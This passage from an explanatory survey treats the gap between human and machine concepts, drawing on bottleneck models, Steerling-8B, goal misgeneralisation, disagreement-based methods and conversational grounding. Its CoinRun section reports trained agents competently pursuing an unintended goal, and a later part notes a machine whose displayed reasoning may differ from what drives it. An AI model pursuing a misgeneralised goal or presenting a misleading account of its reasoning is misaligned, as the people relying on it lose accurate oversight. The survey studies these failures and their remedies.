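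Marconato and colleagues prove that variables meeting their definition can't leak. They also describe a case in which full labels failed to prevent leakage. A network learned the shape and size of simple figures that always appeared in the middle of the picture. When the researchers moved the figures towards two opposite corners, they could predict better than chance which corner a figure was near from the "shape" and "size" variables alone. The network hadn't learned to keep position out of those variables, because position never varied during training.

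The definition also has a version for concepts that affect one another. Someone who knows that heating metal changes its colour would accept a variable as "temperature" only if raising the temperature also changed the machine's variable for colour. This version is close to the strictest grade of agreement between the owner and the robot, in which their concepts are connected in the same way.

The standard is hard to apply outside a simulation. A designer can change the thickness of a computer-generated cup and nothing else, but can seldom do that with photographs. Marconato and colleagues also accept that only studies with users can show which rules people are able to follow. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that two parties will sort objects alike. The owner and the robot could agree completely about "thickness" while she counts anything under 3 mm as "thin" and the robot counts only what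 is under 2 mm.

### Detecting that a concept is missing

We could easily diagnose the problem in the colour example because we knew that the robot needed the concept of shape. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a list lacks a concept when nobody knows which one is missing.

Parisini and colleagues imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and finds her way using her distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one to fall whenever the other rises. But if distances are measured around the globe at the traveller's own depth, going deeper brings her closer to both poles at once. Depth isn't one of her concepts, and it contradicts the relationship she expects between the two distances. They call this concept frustration.

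The test multiplies the signs of the three pairwise relationships among the two known concepts and the hidden concept. If the product is negative, the three concepts are frustrated. Here, the two distances are negatively related to each other, and each is negatively related to depth, so the product is negative.

To find possible hidden concepts, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal states into many separate features without using labels. They compare these features with the directions that represent the named concepts in a bottleneck model, giving most weight to differences that affect the answer in uncertain cases. If a hidden feature has a similarity of 0.6 with one known concept and 0.5 with another, and the signs conflict, its frustration score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In simulations, this weighted score detected frustration, but ordinary similarity did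 not reliably detect it.

Frustration can also make a bottleneck less accurate. In a simplified mathematical model, the best accuracy anyone can achieve using only the known concepts is

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(*s*/*r*)

where *s* is the strength of the useful signal in the known concepts and *r* is the variation they can't account for. If *s* and *r* are equal, the accuracy is 75%. If a hidden concept works against the known ones and cuts *s* to a third of *r*, accuracy falls to 67%. In 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models did worse when there was frustration than when the hidden concept reinforced the known ones. Unrestricted networks did about equally well in both cases, so the task itself had not become harder.

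The evidence from real data is much more limited. One test used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which can accompany either. The other test involved telling gulls from terns in photographs. In both tests, adding the missing concept to the bottleneck lowered the frustration score.

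Each result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.0488) and came from ten rounds of training on overlapping parts of the same data, which makes *p*-values less reliable. The researchers deliberately chose concepts they knew were frustrated, so they have yet to show that the method can find a gap nobody suspected. A low score wouldn't prove that a list was complete either, since a missing concept may be consistent with the known ones.

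### Bottlenecks in language models

A short list of concepts may be enough for sorting dishes, but a language model has to write about almost anything. Early bottlenecks for text were built for narrow tasks. One 2025 project sorted news using categories such as sport and business. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many existing methods depend on a fixed list of concepts, often proposed by a language model.

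Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a much larger attempt, an 8-billion-parameter language model that can trace the text it produces to named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. An existing language model tagged 44 million short passages with their topics, purpose and tone. Software grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, and the language model named the groups. Removing poor groups and merging duplicates left 33,732 concepts. The team then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text.

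Just before Steerling chooses a word, it splits its internal state into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

*k* is the contribution of the named concepts, *u* comes from a much larger set of concepts that the model learns without names, and *ε* is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. A user can make a concept stronger or weaker without retraining the model.

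The bottleneck reduced performance only a little. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests on models of different sizes, the reduction didn't grow as the models got larger, and the measures of interpretability improved.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that exact sums don't prevent leakage. If the "sports" concept also carries information about gender, its reported contribution can be correct even though its name leaves out the gender information. To discourage this, the team sometimes replaced the model's concept values with values from the labels during training. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, though the penalty detects only linear relationships.

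A high score on one of the interpretability measures also doesn't mean that people can readily understand a prediction. The measure gives the share of the prediction that comes from concepts, but it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If 10% of a word's score came from named concepts, 80% from unnamed ones and 10% from neither, the measure would be 90%. The unnamed concepts were not on the human-readable list, so people have to examine them to work out what they mean. Some do make sense once examined. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling and another for "you" in six languages.

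Madsen and colleagues did check the names with people. Nine people saw lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts, without the names. In 55% of their responses they recognised a concept, and in 17% they judged the list incoherent or noisy. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated how well various names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. The language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

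This is good evidence that most of the names suit their word lists, but weaker evidence that Steerling shares the concepts. People can agree that "sarcasm" is the right name for a list of words and still disagree about which headlines are sarcastic. Steerling also learned to apply its concepts from labels supplied by another AI model. A language model judged those labels on new passages and gave them an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant the concept was barely present. People rated concept labels on only 50 passages, and those labels came from an earlier stage of the labelling, not from Steerling.

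## What should a machine do when its examples leave a concept open?

Human labels can bring a machine's concepts closer to people's, but they never cover every case the machine will meet. When the labels fit more than one concept, most learning methods pick one without indicating that others fit too. If the machine acts on that concept and it isn't the one people meant, the machine can become very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

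### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Only the coin earned a reward. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore fitted every training level equally well, just as "glass" and "thin" both fit the owner's eight labels.

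The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, since the agent always earned it by reaching the coin, but the training levels never separated reaching the coin from reaching the end.

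"Go right" describes the agent's behaviour better than "go to the end", because when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there. Another part of the same system, which estimates how much reward to expect, had learned a different goal, which was not the coin either. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was missing.

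The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training that fits more than one goal may produce the wrong one.

The goal an agent learns depends on its inductive bias and is hard to guess in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly went by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found instead that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another goal. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs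 of 24 objects, some with unfamiliar colours or shapes.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object separately for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. After the second round, the agents were still attracted to features of the first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new feature. If the household robot learned this way, a year of sorting glass for recycling could make it slower to learn "thin" from thin glass objects.

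### How many unusual levels does training need?

The obvious remedy is to train on cases where the goals call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

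Other tasks need more examples that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested three maze tasks. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two. In the third, 1% was enough.

Rare cases have little influence on ordinary training because it rewards a high average score. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, and one that looks for the cheese averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either mouse.

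Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead try to minimise the agent's worst-case regret. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the score the agent gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on most levels but 1 where the cheese is elsewhere. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. The researchers proved that perfect training of this kind rules out goal misgeneralisation on any mixture of the available levels. Their most powerful version worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it had to be given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate this score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on one task.

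The method also relies on correct rewards in the unusual levels, so someone must already have decided that the goal is the cheese rather than the corner. The robot's owner has not yet said whether the porcelain cup is fragile, so this kind of training can't settle the question.

### When a concept splinters

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong sees goal misgeneralisation as part of a wider problem he calls model splintering. A concept works in familiar conditions because the features that define it occur together. In new conditions, some of those features appear without the others, and the concept no longer determines what to do. If everything in a house were either thin glass or thick iron, nobody would need to ask whether thinness or the material made things fragile. A porcelain cup would raise that question, because it is thin but not made of glass.

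Armstrong's formal definition covers reward functions, which give a score to each situation. A reward function splinters when two or more simple ways of extending it to the new conditions agree on the old cases but not on the new ones. The extensions must be simple because contrived ones always exist, such as "thin things, except this particular cup". But as with "grue", two machines with different basic terms could disagree about what is simple, and so about whether a concept has splintered.

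A concept can also splinter in a way the machine can't yet describe. The cup is a new combination of features the robot already uses, so the robot can compare what its rules imply about it. But those features describe a laptop badly, so the robot would need a new feature before it could state the alternatives.

Armstrong's proposed solution is concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. This describes an aim rather than a method. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to achieve it in the coin game:

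1. An agent learned which situations earned a reward when the coin was at the end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward.
3. An algorithm compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
4. A person could then compare a typical image for each goal and choose the coin.
5. The agent trained on the new levels, using the chosen goal as its reward.

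| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both candidate goals equally | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal the person chose | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did little better than random moves to the right, so it probably got most of its coins by accident. With a single answer from a person, the agent did about six percentage points better than it did by pursuing both goals, but it still missed the coin on 28% of levels. None of the four agents trained with real rewards for the moved coins, so it is unclear how many of those levels were too difficult. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it arrived at the right two candidates.

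### Keeping several rules at once

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced a method called DivDis, based on a similar principle, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand could learn to tell them apart by the animal or by the background. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which is right. The same problem occurs in medicine, where many chest X-rays of collapsed lungs show the drain that doctors insert as treatment. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and so do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

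DivDis trains a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. Training makes this total as small as possible:

errors on labelled examples + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × imbalance

Mutual information is the number of bits that one head's answers give about another's. DivDis measures it on unlabelled examples from the new setting. The last term discourages a head from giving nearly everything the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. After training, the program finds the examples on which the heads disagree most. A person labels them, and the program keeps the most accurate head.

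Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head can disagree with another on every object and still use the same feature. Suppose the robot's first head has learned "glass", and the robot compares possible second heads on all sixteen objects in the house.

| Second head | Disagrees with "glass" on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0 objects | 1 bit |
| Not glass | 16 objects | 1 bit |
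| Thin | 8 objects | 0 bits |

Of the 256 rules that fit the owner's labels, "thin" is the only one that has no mutual information with "glass" across the house, so DivDis should find it. A label for the cup would then show which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land. DivDis got 82.4% right on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently, which tend to learn the same shortcut. With four labelled examples from the new setting, it also beat two other methods that used 128. It scored lower on a set of celebrity faces, with 55% on the hardest group. Another method reached 81% on that group when its designers could use group labels to adjust it, and 41% when they couldn't.

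Later tests showed that DivDis is sensitive to its set-up. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined DivDis and a similar method. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled examples had the wrong mix of features, and by up to 20 points with the second-best network design and pretraining instead of the best.

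The household robot shows why the mix matters. Suppose it compares heads using only the eight objects its owner hasn't labelled. "Glass" and "thin" give opposite answers for all eight, so their mutual information is 1 bit and DivDis would avoid the pair. DivDis might instead choose "at least two of glass, thin and hollow" as the second rule. This rule fits the owner's eight labels and has no mutual information with "glass" on the eight unlabelled objects, but it misclassifies four of them.

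A machine can keep all the heads instead of choosing one. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) describes a method that gives more weight to the heads that best fit a few new labels, without retraining the network. This could help when people disagree, since a robot could weight the same heads differently for its owner and her neighbour.

### How many questions does the robot need?

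At best, a yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate half of the remaining rules, so identifying the right one among *N* rules takes at least log₂ *N* questions in the worst case. The number of questions depends heavily on which rules the robot starts with.

| Rules the robot considers | Rules that fit the eight labels | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about one feature | 2 | 1 |
| Rules about glass and thinness | 4 | 2 |
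| Rules about glass, thinness and hollowness | 16 | 4 |
| All possible rules | 256 | 8 |

If only the rules "glass" and "thin" remain, the robot can decide between them by asking about any one of the eight unlabelled objects. If "glass and thin" and "glass or thin" are also possible, it can identify the right rule by asking about the porcelain cup and the paperweight. If it considers every possible rule, it has to ask about all eight objects, so it isn't generalising at all. Preferring rules about one feature reduces the number of questions from eight to one, provided that the owner's concept is that simple.

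A wrong bias can be worse than none. Suppose the robot assumes that only glass things are fragile and considers two rules, "glass" and "glass and thin". These differ only for thick glass, so it asks about the paperweight. The owner truthfully answers that it isn't fragile. The robot is now certain that the rule is "glass and thin" and has no reason to ask anything else, but it is wrong about four objects, including the porcelain cup. It never asked about the cup because the cup isn't fragile under either rule.

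Methods that keep several rules have this problem too. Benoit and colleagues point out that if the right rule isn't among the heads, the person choosing between them can't add it. They also found no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads, so simply adding more doesn't solve the problem.

A machine can also waste questions by refining a mistaken concept. Armstrong and colleagues mention a well-known story about a classifier that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. If that classifier asked about the pictures it was least sure of, it would probably ask about partly cloudy ones, and the answers would teach it little about tanks.

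The robot can partly protect itself by asking some questions at random. After the paperweight, seven objects in the house remain unlabelled, and four of them contradict "glass and thin". One random question would have a 4/7 (57%) chance of revealing the mistake. A contradicting answer would show the robot that its list of rules was incomplete, though not which rule was missing. But random questions are less efficient when the right rule is already on the list, as Lee and colleagues observed.

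### When should a machine decline to answer?

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the case to someone else. Designers measure its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied this to a classifier that gave five guesses for each ImageNet picture. With a coverage of almost 60%, they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the right answer would be missing from the five guesses for at most 2% of the pictures it answered.

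That guarantee holds only if the new pictures come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, so it would not help with the moved coins. A robot that has learned "glass" could also be completely confident that a porcelain cup is sturdy.

A stricter approach is to answer only when all the rules that still fit the examples agree. With the two rules "glass" and "thin", the robot would classify half the objects in the house correctly and decline to classify the rest. With all 256 rules, it would decline to classify any unlabelled object. But if it considered only the rules "glass" and "glass and thin", it would still confidently misclassify the cup.

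In "knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008, a machine receives the correct answer whenever it says "I don't know". It must be accurate whenever it does answer, and it can decline only a limited number of times. If the machine starts with *N* rules, one of which is right, and the answers it receives contain no mistakes, it declines at most *N* − 1 times, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. With the two rules "glass" and "thin", the robot would decline only once.

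Sometimes a machine can't decline, as when a robot is already holding the cup and has to put it somewhere. It can still choose an action that is safe under every rule it is considering, such as wrapping anything that might be fragile. The CoinRun agent that pursued both goals did something similar.

### Is the question worth asking?

Caution and questions both take time. Suppose the robot is packing the eight objects on which "glass" and "thin" disagree. Wrapping an object takes one minute, and interrupting the owner takes two minutes of her time. Wrapping everything takes eight minutes. If the robot asks about the cup first, the question takes two minutes and wrapping the fragile objects takes four, for a total of six. But if it had only the cup to pack, wrapping it without asking would be faster.

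A robot that considered all 256 rules would need sixteen minutes to ask eight questions and four more to wrap, so it too should wrap everything without asking. A question is most useful when the robot can apply the answer to many other cases, and this again depends on its inductive bias.

How a robot asks also matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robots that learn what people want by asking for their preferences. Their method asks about features that the person's earlier input left unresolved, and explains which features to consider. In simulations with few questions, choosing questions this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped significantly, and helped more together. If the household robot asks its owner whether to wrap the cup, she might say no because it was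 cheap. She is more likely to give a useful answer if she knows the robot is trying to find out whether thinness matters.

The owner may never have considered whether a laptop is fragile, in which case she partly decides what the word covers as she answers. The robot could ask again another day to see whether her view is stable. Even in the study by Marti and colleagues, people sometimes changed their answer to a repeated question. If the owner keeps changing her mind, more questions about the word won't help much, and the robot would do better to ask how she wants it to carry the laptop.

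When several answers are reasonable, a machine can present them all. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a language model trained to list different interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. It can be trained on questions that annotators disagreed about, and it earns more reward on ambiguous questions for covering more of the accepted answers. Presenting several answers leaves the choice to the user, but it works better for text than for a robot, which can put the laptop on only one shelf.

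## How do people and machines repair a misunderstanding?

A robot can ask its owner about a doubtful case only if it suspects that their concepts might differ there. Many differences appear later, when one acts on a word and the other notices that something is wrong. Repair is how speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding.

### How people check that they have understood each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, the process by which people establish that a listener has understood a speaker. The speaker first says something (the presentation phase), and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it (the acceptance phase). In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". On this account, he hasn't succeeded in asking his question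 until she shows that she has understood it.

A listener may fail to notice that someone spoke, notice without hearing the words, or hear the words without understanding them. Speakers therefore look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", continued attention or a relevant reply. A reply can also expose a misunderstanding. In a joke that Clark and Brennan use as an example, a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he says he is ticklish. His reply shows her that he took "get hold of" literally, so she asks where he lives instead.

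People also try to keep the total work for both parties low. A speaker who can't remember a name may say "what's his name" and let the listener supply it, because that takes less effort overall than searching alone for a perfect description. A machine that leaves its user to notice, diagnose and correct every misunderstanding puts all this work on the user.

In grounding, the partners seek only enough understanding for their current purpose. A robot might take "fragile" to mean "made of glass". If its owner asks it to put the fragile things away when only a wine glass and an iron casserole are on the table, it will put away the wine glass, as she intended. She then has good evidence that it understood her, and no reason to doubt it until it leaves a porcelain cup on the table.

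### Agreeing to call it "the ice skater"

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) measured how the work of grounding falls as two people talk. They tested eight pairs of Stanford students. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same twelve cards showing abstract figures. One told the other how to arrange the cards, and they did this six times, with a new order each time. In the first round, one student described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth round, the description was just "the ice skater".

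The students giving directions used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the last. In the first round, 18% of placements consisted of a simple description followed by an "okay", compared with 84% in the last.

Descriptions can also be shorter when fewer cards remain, since the last card hardly needs one. In the first round, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words from each position to the next, but in the sixth round they shrank by only 0.4, because people had come to rely on names they had already agreed on. If they had only been giving enough information to pick out a card, the decrease should have stayed the same. In earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply.

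Brennan and Clark later argued that two people who settle on a name form a conceptual pact, which Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) describe as a temporary agreement on how to conceptualise an object. Pacts are largely specific to a conversation. In one experiment Brennan and Clark published in 1996, people in different conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. People who said "loafer" to distinguish one shoe from others often kept saying it to the same partner when there was only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough, but they were more likely to switch back to "shoe" with a new partner.

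The students in the card experiment made errors in only 2% of placements, but they had to agree about twelve figures. Two people who both call a figure "the ice skater" might disagree about whether a thirteenth figure, with one arm, is also an ice skater. Similarly, a pact helps a robot fetch the right cup but doesn't establish which other cups the word covers.

Language models have not settled on shared expressions with a partner as readily as people do. In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi had models play repeated games of describing and identifying pictures. Some models understood a partner's increasingly short descriptions but did not spontaneously shorten their own. Models can seemingly be trained to do this. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Hua, Wang and Artzi trained models on examples of people settling on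 shorter expressions, and the models then did significantly better in two tests.

Models have also tended to skip the checks that grounding depends on. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models using conversation logs. The models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early grounding problems predicted later breakdowns. All these studies tested models that have since been replaced, so the size of the gap may have changed.

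### Working out what a speaker means

A listener can sometimes avoid a misunderstanding by considering what else the speaker could have said. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed a mathematical version of this idea, which researchers call the Rational Speech Acts model. It starts with a literal listener, who knows only which objects each word applies to. If the word *w* applies to the object *r*, the literal listener gives *r* the probability

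L₀(*r* | *w*) = 1 / (number of objects *w* applies to)

and otherwise gives it zero. A speaker who wants to be understood prefers words that would lead this listener to the right object:

S₁(*w* | *r*) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(*r* | *w*) − *D*(*w*)])

Here *D*(*w*) is the effort of saying the word, and α is how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful one. Finally, a listener who reasons about the speaker uses Bayes' rule:

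L₁(*r* | *w*) ∝ S₁(*w* | *r*) P(*r*)

where P(*r*) is how likely the speaker was to mean *r* before saying anything.

Suppose the robot's owner is talking about one of three faces. One is plain, one has glasses, and one has glasses and a hat. She can say only "glasses" or "hat", and neither word takes any effort. All three faces are equally likely, and α is 1.

| Face | Chance she says "glasses" | Chance she says "hat" | Literal listener hears "glasses" | Reasoning listener hears "glasses" |
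|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Glasses | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Glasses and hat | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

To describe the face with glasses and a hat, the speaker is twice as likely to say "hat" as "glasses", because "hat" would lead a literal listener to the right face every time and "glasses" only half the time. If she says "glasses", the reasoning listener therefore considers the face with only glasses three times as likely as the one with both, and gives it a probability of 3/4. If α were 4, the speaker would choose the more useful word more reliably, and that probability would rise to 94%.

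Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States. Some chose a word for an object, and others bet on which object a speaker meant. One type of display had a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, so "blue" applied to two objects. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the model gives the blue square a probability of 60% after hearing "blue", because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". The researchers measured how much each object stood out to a separate group, and used the result as P(*r*). According to Goodman (2018), the model accounted for 98% of the variation in listeners' bets. But everyone already agreed on what counts as blue or a circle, so the experiment could not show what happens when concepts differ.

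### When one word covers something else

Suppose the face with glasses but no hat also has a wide hairband, and its glasses are rimless. The owner doesn't count a hairband as a hat but counts rimless glasses as glasses. She asks equally often for each of the two faces with glasses and chooses her words as in the table above. Her robot uses the same model but may apply the words differently.

| Robot | Probability of the face without a hat after "glasses" | How often it picks the right face |
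|---|---|---|
| Applies both words as she does, but listens literally | 1/2 | 67% |
| Applies both words as she does and reasons about her choice | 3/4 | 75% |
| Reasons, but counts the hairband as a hat | 1/2 | 50% |
| Reasons, but doesn't count rimless glasses | 0 | 50% |

(The last column assumes that the robot chooses each face as often as its probability suggests.)

The robot that counts the hairband as a hat agrees with its owner about which faces have glasses, but it now interprets the word "glasses" less accurately. It thinks that "hat" and "glasses" both apply to both faces, so it can't work out which face she means from her choice of "glasses". An owner who noticed the mistake would probably explain what she meant by "glasses", which wouldn't help because the robot is wrong about "hat".

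The robot that ignores rimless glasses is wrong as often as the other robot, but it is harder to correct because it is certain that "glasses" means the face with the hat. It has no reason to ask, unlike the other robot, which can detect that it is guessing.

A robot could instead treat its owner's vocabulary as uncertain. *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (Smith, Goodman and Frank, 2013) describes a model that combines reasoning about speakers with learning what their words mean. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its owner counting and not counting hairbands as hats. When she says "glasses", it gives the face without a hat a probability of 9/14 (64%). If she then confirms that she meant that face, the robot can also learn something about "hat", even though nobody has used the word. Someone who counted hairbands as hats would have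 said "glasses" for that face only half the time, while someone who didn't would always have said it. The probability that she doesn't count hairbands as hats therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

This works only for differences the robot considers. If it doesn't consider that rimless glasses might count, her confirmation would seem impossible, just as an answer can contradict every rule on a robot's list. The robot would detect that something was wrong but couldn't identify which word to revise.

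### What people leave unsaid to robots

People leave out a lot when they expect a listener to fill it in. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The 750 instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with a single step and only 15.8 words for tasks with three or more.

Xu and Wu split each step into an action, an object and a destination, and measured how much of this people stated. Suppose the robot's owner says "Put the fragile things in the top cupboard" when there are three of them. There are three steps and nine pieces of information:

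- **Coverage** is the share of the information that the instruction includes in some form. Here it is 9/9, because she mentions the action, objects and destination.
- **Groundedness** is the share that the words identify directly. It is 6/9, because the robot has to work out which three objects are fragile.
- **Decomposition** is the number of steps she states separately, divided by the number of steps. It is 1/3.

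As tasks grew from one step to three or more, coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74, groundedness from 0.89 to 0.27, and decomposition from 1.00 to 0.21.

The researchers then used 120 tasks to test three robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The strongest, π₀.₅, succeeded 38.0% of the time when an instruction spelled out every step, 35.2% when it had to identify things from a description, such as "the bin on the left", and 26.9% when the instruction left out the objects and destinations. When the instruction gave a purpose instead of actions, as in "I want the objects sorted by color", success fell to 22.8% if the instruction still named some things directly and 18.8% if it gave only the purpose. Combining steps by describing a whole set of objects at once lowered success by 10.4 percentage points compared with spelled-out instructions for the same tasks.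 People leave out more of the steps in longer tasks, where the models have the most difficulty supplying them.

The people in the study were writing for another person and might have been more explicit with a robot. The descriptions that π₀.₅ handled well also relied mostly on visible features such as colour and position, so they provide little evidence of how it would handle "fragile".

Robots can also fail for reasons other than misunderstanding. π₀-FAST, another of the models, succeeded 8.2% of the time when given fully specified steps all together and 19.5% of the time when given the same steps one at a time. Returning the robot's arm to its starting position between steps also helped. If an owner responded to such a failure by explaining her words again, she would not be addressing its cause.

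### Repairing the interpretation instead of the result

When a machine fills in details that a person left out of a request, the person usually sees only the result. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to make a science-camp poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". She imagines bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If she replies that it looks too childish, the system might change the colours, the lettering or the pictures, including parts she already liked.

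Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system show users its interpretation and let them correct it. They call the interpretation a conceptual frame, which is someone's picture of what matters for a particular task. Two frames can differ in seven ways, and each difference suggests a different repair.

| Part of the frame | How the two might differ about the poster | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
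| Attributes | The system doesn't consider the amount of text | Tell it to take this into account |
| Values | She wants bold shapes, and it chooses cartoons | Show two versions and ask which is closer |
| Relations | She expects line spacing to grow with letter size | State the connection |
| Constraints | She needs the pictures to be scientifically accurate | Set this as a requirement |
| Aims | She wants it easy to read, and the system aims for novelty | Say which to aim for |
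| Importance | Both care about accessibility and beauty, but rank them differently | Change the weights |
| Broader framing | It has a birthday invitation in mind, and she has a children's museum | Suggest the other comparison |

People can also change the frame indirectly. They might mention that the poster will be seen from across a school hallway, which adds information about the situation, or ask the system to imagine a child looking at it from that distance, which changes how it reasons. Either could lead the system to use larger letters and stronger contrast without being asked to.

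The best way to repair a misunderstanding depends on how well the person understands the problem. Someone who knows that a poster's lettering is too formal can say so, but someone who knows only that the poster feels wrong may learn more from comparing two versions than from proposing a change. A good repair leaves the satisfactory parts alone, and the process can stop once the remaining differences don't matter for the task.

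The same approach could help the owner who finds that her robot has left the porcelain cup unprotected. If the robot showed that it was judging fragility by "glass", she could replace that attribute with "thin". If it showed both attributes but gave "thin" too little weight, she could increase it. If she couldn't see the attributes, she might just tell the robot to wrap the cup, and it would make the same mistake with the next one.

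*Alignment Games* presents a framework but does not test its effects. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it partly by analysing existing systems, and applied it to problems that earlier studies had found in software for writing quizzes, creating computer art and supporting arguments. Teachers using the quiz software found that it sometimes focused on the wrong parts of a text. The researchers suggest that the software could show how it judges what is "important", so that a teacher could remove word frequency and give more weight to cause and effect. They acknowledge that a different mismatch might have caused the original problem, and that nobody has tested whether these repairs save people effort.

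The displayed frame might not match what drives the machine's behaviour either. Subramonyam and colleagues accept this and treat the frame as a tool for working together. But if the robot displays "thin" while still choosing by "glass", its owner will wrongly think that editing the description has repaired the concept. She would need to test the robot on new objects, just as one would test whether a language model that can define a concept can also apply it.

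### Communicating without a shared code

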